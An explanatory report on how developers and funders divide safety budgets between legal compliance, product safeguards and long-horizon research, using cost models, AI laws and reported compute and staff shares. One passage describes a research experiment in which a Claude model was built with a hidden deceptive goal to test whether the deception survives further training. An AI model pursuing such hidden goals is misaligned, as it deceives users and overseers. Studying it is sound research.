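# Dividing a safety budget between compliance and long-horizon AI safety research

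## The choice and the ideas needed to follow it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they malfunction, or they pursue goals their makers never intended. Some of this work is compliance, which has deadlines. A company may have to meet a law's requirements before the law takes effect, or pass an audit before a large customer will sign, and it cannot sell if it misses the date. Researchers doing long-horizon work look for ways to control systems far more capable than today's. They have no deadline, and may succeed in ten years or never. Both kinds of work draw on the same money, engineers and often computers, so anyone who pays for safety has to decide how to divide the budget between them.

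Compliance and long-horizon safety research are hard to compare. A company can usually estimate what missing a legal deadline would cost, but it can only guess at the harm from neglecting a piece of research, because that harm has not happened and would come from a system that nobody has built.

### Who has to choose, and what they divide

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most resources to divide, and much of what they divide is computing power, or compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that uses its chips to serve customers, build stronger models and do safety research. It assumes a starting allocation of 45% for customers, 50% for building stronger models and 5% for safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does share its compute across uses. Gan quotes the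 company's stock-market filing, which describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates compute, but the company does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Compute is also a poor gauge of some safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research needs skilled people more than chips. Developers divide staff as well as compute. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 employees were moving to safety projects, on top of dozens who had already moved, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The blogger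 thezvi puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the larger transfer involved roughly 2% of the staff. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". A safety budget would not include the time and sales lost to such delays.

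Companies that deploy AI buy a model from a developer and build it into their own business. Anthropic alone had more than 11,900 customers that each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. For a bank that runs its customer service on such a model, the safety budget is money and staff time. The bank can test the model, filter its answers and keep records for its regulator, but it cannot change how the developer trained the model. It also has little commercial reason to pay for research on models that are ten years away.

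Governments write the rules that create compliance work, and they also pay for research. For example, the British public funder UKRI used a doctoral training centre to support *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They advise governments to fund expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, arguing that both keep their value whether very powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

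Philanthropic funders divide their safety budgets by making grants. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, announced $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos had not checked the allegation in that headline. METR says that it refuses money from AI companies, though developers give it a good deal of free use of their models. Donors' budgets may also shrink without warning. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that prominent donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely it is that the leading developers will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another thought that such a loss might not matter much,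 because safety funding would be worth less if it happened.

### Three classes of safety work

Compliance work is safety work that an organisation does to meet a legal, contractual or regulatory duty, usually by a fixed date. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several American states now require companies to publish a description of their safety practices. Writing that description and keeping it accurate is compliance work. Anthropic has both a "frontier compliance framework" and a voluntary safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the compliance document the weaker of the two and says it contains no binding provisions on models the company deploys only internally. If he is right, a developer could fully meet this duty without reducing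 a serious risk.

Product safeguards protect a system that is on sale or about to be. For example, Anthropic filters biology requests to keep Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Amodei cites this filtering in defending the company's record, and thezvi agrees that it came at substantial cost. This is plausible, because a filter strict enough to stop a weapon-maker will presumably also turn away some honest biologists.

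Long-horizon safety research aims to make later, more capable systems safe, with no product or legal deadline attached. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example from 2023, when Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive its users. The model would have an open goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers, and see whether the deception persisted. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, warned that the training might simply remove it. Hubinger replied that such a result would be hard to interpret, because the team might not have tried hard enough to produce deception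 in the first place. No law required the experiment, and neither man could say beforehand what they would learn from it.

Some work fits more than one class, and dangerous-capability testing is the clearest case. Testers check whether a model can, for example, help someone design a pathogen or break into a computer network. Sarma and colleagues explain that developers' safety frameworks depend on such tests, because a demonstrated capability triggers stronger protection whether or not the model is on sale. Testing a model just before its release is a product safeguard, while devising tests for abilities that no model has yet is long-horizon research. Testing may also become compliance work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license.

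One workable rule is to count work as compliance if the organisation would stop doing it once it was no longer required. Work it would continue belongs with product safeguards if it protects a current system and with long-horizon research if it does not. Under this rule, two companies running identical tests could report different compliance spending. If a legislature made capability testing compulsory, a developer that already ran the tests and would continue without the law would report no new compliance spending, while a rival that began testing only because of the law would count the whole cost as compliance.

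The border between safety work and capability work is no clearer. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish how they use their compute. Their hypothetical example gives 4% to safeguard classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse, and another 4% to research that does little for capability. A company with that breakdown could truthfully claim to spend 4% or 8% on safety. Their scheme counts research that helps both safety and capability as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, openly make a similar choice. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. That suits their aim of slowing AI progress by limiting compute, but it would work badly for a safety budget, because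 useful safety research would not be counted as safety whenever it also improved the product.

### Expected loss, discounting and marginal return

Expected loss is the chance of a harmful event multiplied by what the event would cost. Suppose a retailer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that its chatbot leaks customer records, and that a leak would cost $2 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000 a year. A filter that lowers the chance to 2% reduces the expected loss to $40,000. The difference, $60,000 a year, is the avoided loss. If the retailer cares only about averages, this is the most it should pay each year for the filter.

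The retailer may have good reason to care about more than its average loss of $100,000 a year. It loses nothing in most years and $2 million in a bad one, and if $2 million would bankrupt it, paying more than $60,000 for the filter is sensible.

Another difficulty arises when the chance of a disaster is tiny and the loss would be enormous. If a project lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million, it reduces the expected loss by $1 million; if it lowers the probability by one in ten million, the reduction is only $100,000. A funder could not determine from past events which figure is right, yet the project's value differs tenfold between them. Sarma and colleagues raise this problem when they warn that people can defend any extra safety spending by pointing to a catastrophe. They also argue that the harm could be severe if powerful AI arrives early, while governments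 and companies are unprepared, whereas money spent too soon on testing and expertise still produces something useful. Neither argument provides the missing probability. They advise favouring spending that does reasonably well across many possible futures, which is sound but offers little help with a project that would be useful in only one of them.

Discounting converts a future sum into its value today. The usual reason for it is that money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. At a yearly rate *r*, a sum that arrives after *t* years has a present value of

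$$\text{present value} = \frac{\text{future sum}}{(1+r)^t}.$$

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $100 million benefit that arrives in two years is worth about $91 million now. If it arrives in twenty years, it is worth about $38 million, and at 10% a year only about $15 million. The choice of rate therefore has little effect on the value of a safeguard that works next month, but it can determine on its own whether research that pays off in two decades seems worth funding.

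Timing can also favour early research. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk, so an earlier discovery can reduce more of the total risk. Discounting reduces the value of a distant benefit, but it does not justify starting late on work that must be finished before the danger arrives.

Marginal return is what the next dollar buys, which can differ from the average return on the dollars already spent. Say the retailer's filter costs $20,000 a year, and a second filter at the same price would lower the chance of a leak from 2% to 1.2%. The second filter would avoid only $16,000 of expected loss, less than its price, so the retailer should buy one filter and spend the other $20,000 elsewhere. Looking only at the total for both filters would obscure this, because together they cost $40,000 and avoid $76,000 of expected loss. With a fixed budget, the general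 rule is to keep moving money to the use where the next dollar buys most, until no move helps.

Returns usually fall as spending rises, and Gan's model accounts for this. In the numerical scenario, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, so a developer that halves the compute slows the research to about 71% of its former pace. Gan then asks where extra compute for safety should come from, and compares the sources by how much risk each removes per unit of service that customers lose. Under the baseline assumptions, capability research is the better source if customers would receive less than 63.5% of all compute once the race to the most capable systems is over. Above that share, it is better to take the compute from customers. Gan says the risk figures behind this threshold are judgments rather than measurements, so the method is more useful here than the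 number.

### The example company

The example company is an invented frontier developer with $85 million to spend on safety over two years. Its figures are also invented, and none is discounted. The budget is small by industry standards. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, which is more than $100 million a day.

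The budget could fund five projects. The compliance package covers everything the company must do before it can legally sell a certain product. Misuse safeguards stop customers from using the company's models to do harm. Agent monitoring watches AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic does this with its own agents. Business Today reports that about 30,000 of them were running at once in August 2026, and that a monitor that checks actions before they take effect blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. Oversight research looks for ways people could check the work of systems more capable than themselves. It begins with a cheap pilot, and the company would pay for the larger second stage from its next budget. Theoretical research studies why AI systems come to pursue the goals they do.

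| Project | Class | Cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliance package | Compliance work | $30 million | The right to sell a product that the company may not lawfully sell without it |
| 2. Misuse safeguards | Product safeguards | $20 million | The yearly chance of a $500 million loss falls from 10% to 4% |
| 3. Agent monitoring | Product safeguards | $25 million | The yearly chance of a $400 million loss falls from 8% to 3% |
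| 4. Oversight research | Long-horizon safety research | $5 million for the pilot; $45 million for the second stage, from the next budget | A 20% chance that the pilot shows the method works, which would be worth $200 million before the cost of the second stage |
| 5. Theoretical research | Long-horizon safety research | $20 million | The chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe falls by 1 in 100,000 |

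Even without the second stage of the oversight research, the five projects would cost $100 million, which is $15 million more than the company has. The compliance package has no dollar value in the table because its worth depends on what the product would earn.

The probabilities look equally exact only because someone made them up. A real company could check the 10% for misuse against its own incident records or ask an insurer, but it would have nothing to check the 1 in 100,000 against. Leaving out discounting also makes the two research projects look better, because their benefits would probably arrive last.

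## What the law requires, and whether compliance should come first

The compliance package takes $30 million of the example company's $85 million, more than any other project. The legal duties differ a good deal from one law to the next, and some of the compliance dates have moved. This weakens the argument that compliance should be funded first because a legislature has already fixed the duty and the date.

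### Duties and dates in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in phases. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for uses it classes as high-risk. The general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Developers must keep technical documentation, among other duties, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce their models' serious risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

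The high-risk rules cover AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing, as the National Law Review explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the deadline for meeting them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028. Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

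Two other European deadlines passed on 2 December 2026. The EU began to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and older generative systems had to start marking their output as AI-made.

The US Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so developers must meet each state's rules separately. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits.

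New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the most detailed of the three state laws. It defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also register with the state, publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year.

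New York also requires large developers to give the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Nathan Calvin had complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contained nothing binding on such use. The summaries partly address his complaint, though a company could report a large risk every quarter and still comply with this requirement. Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

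### What compliance costs

European legislators write in the Omnibus that they delayed the date because technical standards arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected, and because keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. They give no sum in the passages that explain the delay.

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the US federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The remaining $39 billion or so is also a saving to the government, so no developer could use it to plan a budget. The whole estimate depends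 on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the association, argues that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most. His argument is plausible for AI law in general, because a small firm needs much the same legal advice as a large one and has less revenue to pay for it. It matters less for the RAISE Act, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue.

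A developer would do better to build its own estimate, counting only what each law adds to its costs. For New York, a company that already assesses the risks of its internal models pays only to write four summaries a year, while one that has never done so must also pay for the assessment. An average of the two costs would be wrong for both companies. The state laws also overlap, so adding up separate estimates for each law would overstate the total. An incident team that can report within 72 hours can meet California's 15-day limit at little extra cost, and one carefully written framework can probably serve all three states with small changes.

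### Treating a fine as a price

A company can treat the law as a constraint by complying first and then dividing whatever money is left. After spending $30 million on compliance, the example company would have $55 million for four other projects that cost a total of $70 million, so it would still be $15 million short.

Alternatively, the company can treat a fine as the price of breaking the law and compare the cost of compliance with the expected fine, which is the chance of enforcement times the size of the fine. Suppose, for this calculation alone, that the example company has a turnover of $2 billion and risks the EU's maximum fine of 3% of that, or $60 million. If it puts the chance of enforcement at 20%, the expected fine is $12 million, well below the $30 million cost of compliance. New York's fines deter even less. They are capped at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million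 for each later one, so the state would have to impose eleven maximum fines before the total passed $30 million. This calculation therefore favors breaking both laws.

This calculation leaves out the power to stop sales. The EU's AI Office can order a company to comply, and can have a system withdrawn from the market, for the AI systems it supervises directly. If the product would earn $150 million and enforcement would cut off half of that, getting caught would cost $75 million in lost earnings plus the $60 million fine, or $135 million in all. At a 20% chance of enforcement, the expected loss is $27 million, and breaking the law still looks slightly cheaper. At 25%, it is almost $34 million, and complying is cheaper. The company has no way to tell 20% from 25%. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney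 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That is a reason to raise the estimate for New York, but the RAISE Act has no enforcement record from which to calculate one.

The price view has further problems. EU law punishes intentional violations, and a memo concluding that paying the fine costs less than complying would be strong evidence of intent. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that resist its investigations or orders, so a company cannot pay once and carry on. The fines and penalties the AI Office collects go into the EU's general budget, so if a company pays instead of complying, the public still faces the original danger without a safeguard.

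The constraint view is sounder, but the law requires the company to comply only if it sells the product, and the company may decide not to sell. If the product would earn less than $30 million before the cost of compliance, the company should drop both the product and the package. Schruers warned that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, and their owners would presumably make this calculation.

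The company needs the package to sell the product, so it could reasonably pay for it from the product's budget instead of the safety budget. The $85 million safety budget would then cover the other four projects, with $15 million left over. The company as a whole would be no richer, but its managers would weigh the $30 million against the product's earnings, as they should, rather than cut safety research to make a sale possible.

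### The case for paying for compliance first

The argument for putting compliance first is that the duty is binding, its date is known, and meeting it reduces harm. A manager who funds research and misses a legal deadline therefore gives up a certain benefit for a speculative one.

The duty is binding, but only as far as the law's text goes. Much of what the American state laws require is registering, publishing and reporting. The duty justifies paying first for the cheapest work that fully and honestly meets it, but not paying for a longer report or a second consultant ahead of a research project. This limit is hard to enforce in practice, because once compliance is funded first, every team has a reason to call its project compliance. A company can guard against this by asking its lawyers which parts of the compliance package are legally required, and making the rest compete with other projects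 for funding.

The premise that the date is known is weaker. New York's date looks firm, but Europe postponed its high-risk duties through the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to apply. Companies had some warning, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) had appeared the previous November. Until the change became law, though, a cautious company had to prepare for August. Colorado changed the duty itself, replacing its 2024 AI act in May 2026 with a law based on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements, so a company that prepared early for the old act may have paid for tests that Colorado no longer requires.

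Congress could also change the state duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. If her version passes, work done to meet the strictest state's rules should keep its value. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but it is still unclear what form their AI policy will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This uncertainty gives a company some reason to delay compliance work until the rules are final, if it can still finish on time.

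New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, and must still report to the state within 72. Because these reports can come due at any time, the company has to keep trained staff available all year, even in years without incidents.

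Even a firm deadline only determines when the work must be finished. If the package takes six months and the deadline is two years away, the company can start a research project today and still comply on time. It has to keep $30 million in reserve, but it can spend other money first.

### Whether mandated safety spending reduces harm

Nobody has yet measured whether AI laws of this kind prevent serious harm, because the oldest of the American state laws above has been in force for less than a year. The closest evidence comes from American hospitals, which have long had legal duties to protect patients' records and disclose breaches.

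*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security spending before any breach with spending in response to one, and examined the effect of legal pressure to spend. The study covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary. It used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how much each factor multiplied the rate of security failures.

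One version of the analysis, in the study's appendix, priced each organisation's antivirus software, firewalls, encryption and other controls. Each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower when there was no legal pressure, but the coefficients imply a reduction of only about 1% when there was. Reactive spending made no detectable difference with or without legal pressure. Proactive spending was also associated with smaller breaches and lower costs for notifying patients. Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data*, concluded that hospitals could lower their security costs while protecting patients better.

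The same table also shows a large effect in the other direction, because legal pressure itself was associated with a 79% lower failure rate. That figure describes an organisation with no measured security spending, and the advantage shrinks as spending rises. Still, the study hardly supports neglecting legal duties. It suggests that an extra dollar of prevention does less good when the law is the reason for spending it. The Temple summary offers the believable explanation that an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy the mandate instead of analysing its own threats.

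The drop from 4% to 1% is also less certain than it looks. The estimate behind it is slightly less than twice its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, and researchers usually want about twice. The hospitals also weren't assigned to spend voluntarily or under pressure. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for this, but well-run hospitals may both spend early and suffer fewer breaches for reasons the correction doesn't capture.

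A legal duty seems to help most where an organisation manages risk poorly. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance significantly improved security where security operations were immature, but had no effect on actual security where they were mature. If the same holds for AI, a law like New York's would do most for developers that have barely begun to manage their risks, and little for those that already assess them carefully.

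Sincerity may also matter. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They separated substantive adopters, which built security into their daily work, from symbolic adopters, which mainly wanted to look secure. Security spending reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters, and even there the benefit took time to appear. However, the researchers could not observe sincerity directly. They inferred each hospital's group partly from how its likelihood of a breach changed over the years, and partly from traits such as size, age and ownership, so using the groups to explain breaches is at least somewhat circular.

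These results apply only partly to AI. Hospitals, like frontier developers under the RAISE Act, had to disclose their failures. But there are thousands of hospitals and hundreds of breaches to study, compared with only a few frontier developers and no series of AI catastrophes. Hospitals could also buy security products that already worked. The closest equivalents for the example company are misuse safeguards and agent monitoring. Buying a firewall before the first breach is proactive, but it has little in common with oversight research. The hospital studies are therefore much stronger evidence for voluntary product safeguards than for long-horizon research.

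### When a minimum becomes a ceiling, and when a duty pays for research

Companies may do no more than the law requires when doing more has drawbacks and earns no credit. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to implement its published framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to fall out of compliance. Its lawyers have good reason to keep that framework modest and put any ambitious promises in a voluntary document. Anthropic's two frameworks would fit this pattern if Calvin is right that the compliance framework is the weaker one, although that alone would not show that Anthropic wrote them this way to limit its legal risk.

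Outside inspection should help. Angst and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hospitals that faced active inspection were more likely to adopt quality programmes in earnest. Illinois will require audits, but an auditor who checks only whether a company has met the letter of the law may encourage it to do no more than the legal minimum. New York's arrangement looks more promising. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks. Its staff could notice when a framework meets the legal requirements but omits an obvious danger.

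National law can also limit what state legislatures may require. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to the proposed federal act's three-year limit on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He has a point if the federal duties are weak, because a state that discovered a new danger in the first year could do little about it until the fourth. Schruers would answer that companies need one standard they can follow everywhere. Trahan's proposal falls short of that, because developers would still have to track every state that went further.

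Legislators can tie a minimum requirement to the best available practice, so that it rises as practice improves. The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images works this way. If someone could foreseeably use a system to make such images, the company selling it must have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing the material or make it sufficiently less likely to do so.

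A duty of this kind can lead a company to fund research, since a company whose filter falls behind must improve it. But the company can also wait for a competitor to do the research and then copy the result, so the duty creates a stronger demand for finished safeguards than for the research behind them. New York's quarterly summaries raise a different problem, because a developer with no reliable way to measure the catastrophic risk of its internal models can submit a guess instead of developing one. The law will lead to research only if the officials who read the summaries can tell a measurement from a guess.

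The example company's oversight research could one day benefit from such a duty. If a legislature required developers to prove that people can check the work of AI agents, and no good method existed, the $5 million pilot would become a sensible way to prepare. A statute seems much less likely to lead the company to fund the theoretical research, because legislators can order a company to test, report or restrict a system, but they cannot usefully order it to make a theoretical discovery by a given date.

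## How much AI developers put into safety work

If legislators cannot usefully require long-horizon research, developers decide for themselves how much of it to do. Outsiders have only a few figures for judging those decisions.

The usual measure is the safety share, the fraction of a stated total (money, staff or computing power) that goes to safety work. The choice of total matters because the same work can be a large share of one and a tiny share of another. For example, fifty theorists working mostly on paper cost a lot in salaries but use almost no computing power, while a program that screens every customer's request uses a lot of computing power and may need only a few engineers.

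### One developer, many safety shares

The hypothetical compute disclosure in Dean and Larsen's proposal shows how much the safety share can vary. Their developer uses 4% of its compute for safeguard classifiers, 4% for research that does little for capability, 64% for capability research, and 21% to serve customers, and leaves 7% idle.

Suppose also that 6 of the 64 points go to work that helps both safety and capability, such as training agents to follow instructions more reliably. All 6 points would count as capability under Dean and Larsen's rule, but a developer that wanted to look careful could count them as safety.

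| What the developer counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute in use | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that does little for capability | 4% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| That research and the classifiers | 8% | 8.6% | not applicable |
| That research and the work that helps both | 10% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| All of these | 14% | 15.1% | not applicable |

Two cells in the table are empty because running a classifier does not count as research. With the same use of its chips, the developer could truthfully report a safety share anywhere from 4% to 15%, depending on the total it uses and what it counts as safety work. Anyone proposing a minimum safety share would have to specify both first.

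The total is easy to establish, but the counting rule is harder because someone has to judge each project. Dean and Larsen propose having AI systems and people sort the work, publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, and having an outside auditor verify the result. They think stricter auditing could keep the error around 6% even if a company tried to cheat. But a 6% error in the capability figure alone would be almost 4 percentage points of all compute, about as much as the developer they describe spends on non-capability research. An audit that accurate could confirm that a company had greatly slowed its capability research, but it could not reliably distinguish a developer that spends 4% on safety research from one that spends 2%.

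### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research and development driven by AI systems, the share was about 12%.

If the AI-driven work is part of the larger total, the two percentages imply that it used at most about half the compute. If all the research used 100 units, safety got 6. AI-driven research that used 50 units would account for all 6, since 12% of 50 is 6. If it used 25 units, safety got 3 of them, and the other 3 units of safety compute came from the remaining 75, a share of 4%. One likely reason for this lower share is that the remainder includes large training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and mostly serve capability.

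Both percentages are shares of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead reports that 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went toward safety monitoring, which changes the total and narrows safety work to monitoring. Tom's Hardware reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that most of the company's compute goes to research and development. If that was true in July, 6% of research compute was between 3% and 6% of all compute, so the 5% for safety that Gan's model starts from is reasonable. Safety's true share would be higher if Anthropic left the filters on customers' requests out of its research total, as seems likely.

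Business Today reports that Anthropic calls both numbers conservative estimates, presumably meaning that it left doubtful projects out of the safety count. It is better to undercount safety work than to overcount it, but "conservative" is not a rule that other companies could apply to their own projects. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers have no standard method for these measurements.

Anthropic's other caveat, that some safety research needs people more than chips, is fair, but it makes the compute figure hard to use as evidence for or against the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks. Six per cent of research compute doesn't sound substantial, but the claim could still be true if most of the effort is people's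 time. Anthropic would need to publish a staff figure to show that.

A single week is also a small sample. If a training run needing another 50 units had started the following Monday, the safety share would have fallen from 6% to 4% even though the safety researchers' work hadn't changed. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to have independent evaluators monitor these metrics from inside the company. Some have since started work, but thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators would need much of that access to check a safety share, since they would also have to see what the capability teams are doing.

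### OpenAI's 20%, and what became of it

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. It announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. This was clearly long-horizon research. The pledge could be read in at least two ways, however. The team might have use of a fifth of that compute throughout the four years, or it might get the equivalent in instalments of 5% a year.

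OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had secured by 2023. If the company's total compute had doubled every year, the pledged share would have fallen from 20% to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its pledge in full and still spent only a small share of its compute on safety.

OpenAI does not seem to have kept its 20% compute pledge to the Superalignment team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%. These accounts come from former staff and unnamed sources, and a usage log would be better evidence. But the pledge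 had no agreed measure or outside check, so nobody can show that OpenAI kept it either.

In September 2026, OpenAI's research chief told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of computing power had moved to safety. This is probably more computing power than OpenAI originally pledged, although the pledge was for a larger share, 20% of its 2023 compute. If compute doubled each year from 2023 to 2026, the company would have eight times as much, and 5% of that would be twice the original pledge. Taken literally, "moved" also means that the 5 to 10% is in addition to whatever safety work was already using.

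The new use of the compute matters more here. The previous month, OpenAI had said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With a 20% overhead, a job that used to need 100 chips needs 120, so monitoring takes a sixth of the new total. If OpenAI monitored half of its workload this way, monitoring would take 10 units in 110, or about 9% of all its compute, which is within the research chief's range. Much of the 5 to 10% may therefore go to monitoring today's agents, which belongs with product safeguards, and little to the kind of research the 2023 team was set up to do, though the percentages alone aren't enough to tell.

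OpenAI also gave up training time. In August it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on models meant for release so that it could harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was also on hold at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A pause like this may cost more than running some safety teams for a year, but it doesn't add to the compute a company can report as safety work.

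### Counting people and papers

Safety research depends heavily on people, so the share of staff working on it should be more informative than the share of compute. Developers don't publish that share, and they declined to give a columnist their numbers, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them (Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public material, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

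The method could overcount or undercount safety staff. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows, and even participants in bug bounties, who are often outsiders paid for each flaw they find. Some of these people may not be employees. But a search of public profiles misses anyone whose profile doesn't mention safety work, and a count of full-time safety staff leaves out everyone who does it part of the time. If three hundred engineers each spent a third of their week on safety, they would do the work of a hundred full-time staff, but none of them would be counted.

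Anthropic made roughly this objection, saying that its key teams all do safety work and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the real number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said their estimates were too low. All three again declined to supply a better figure, which weakens the complaint, since each could quickly have produced its own count.

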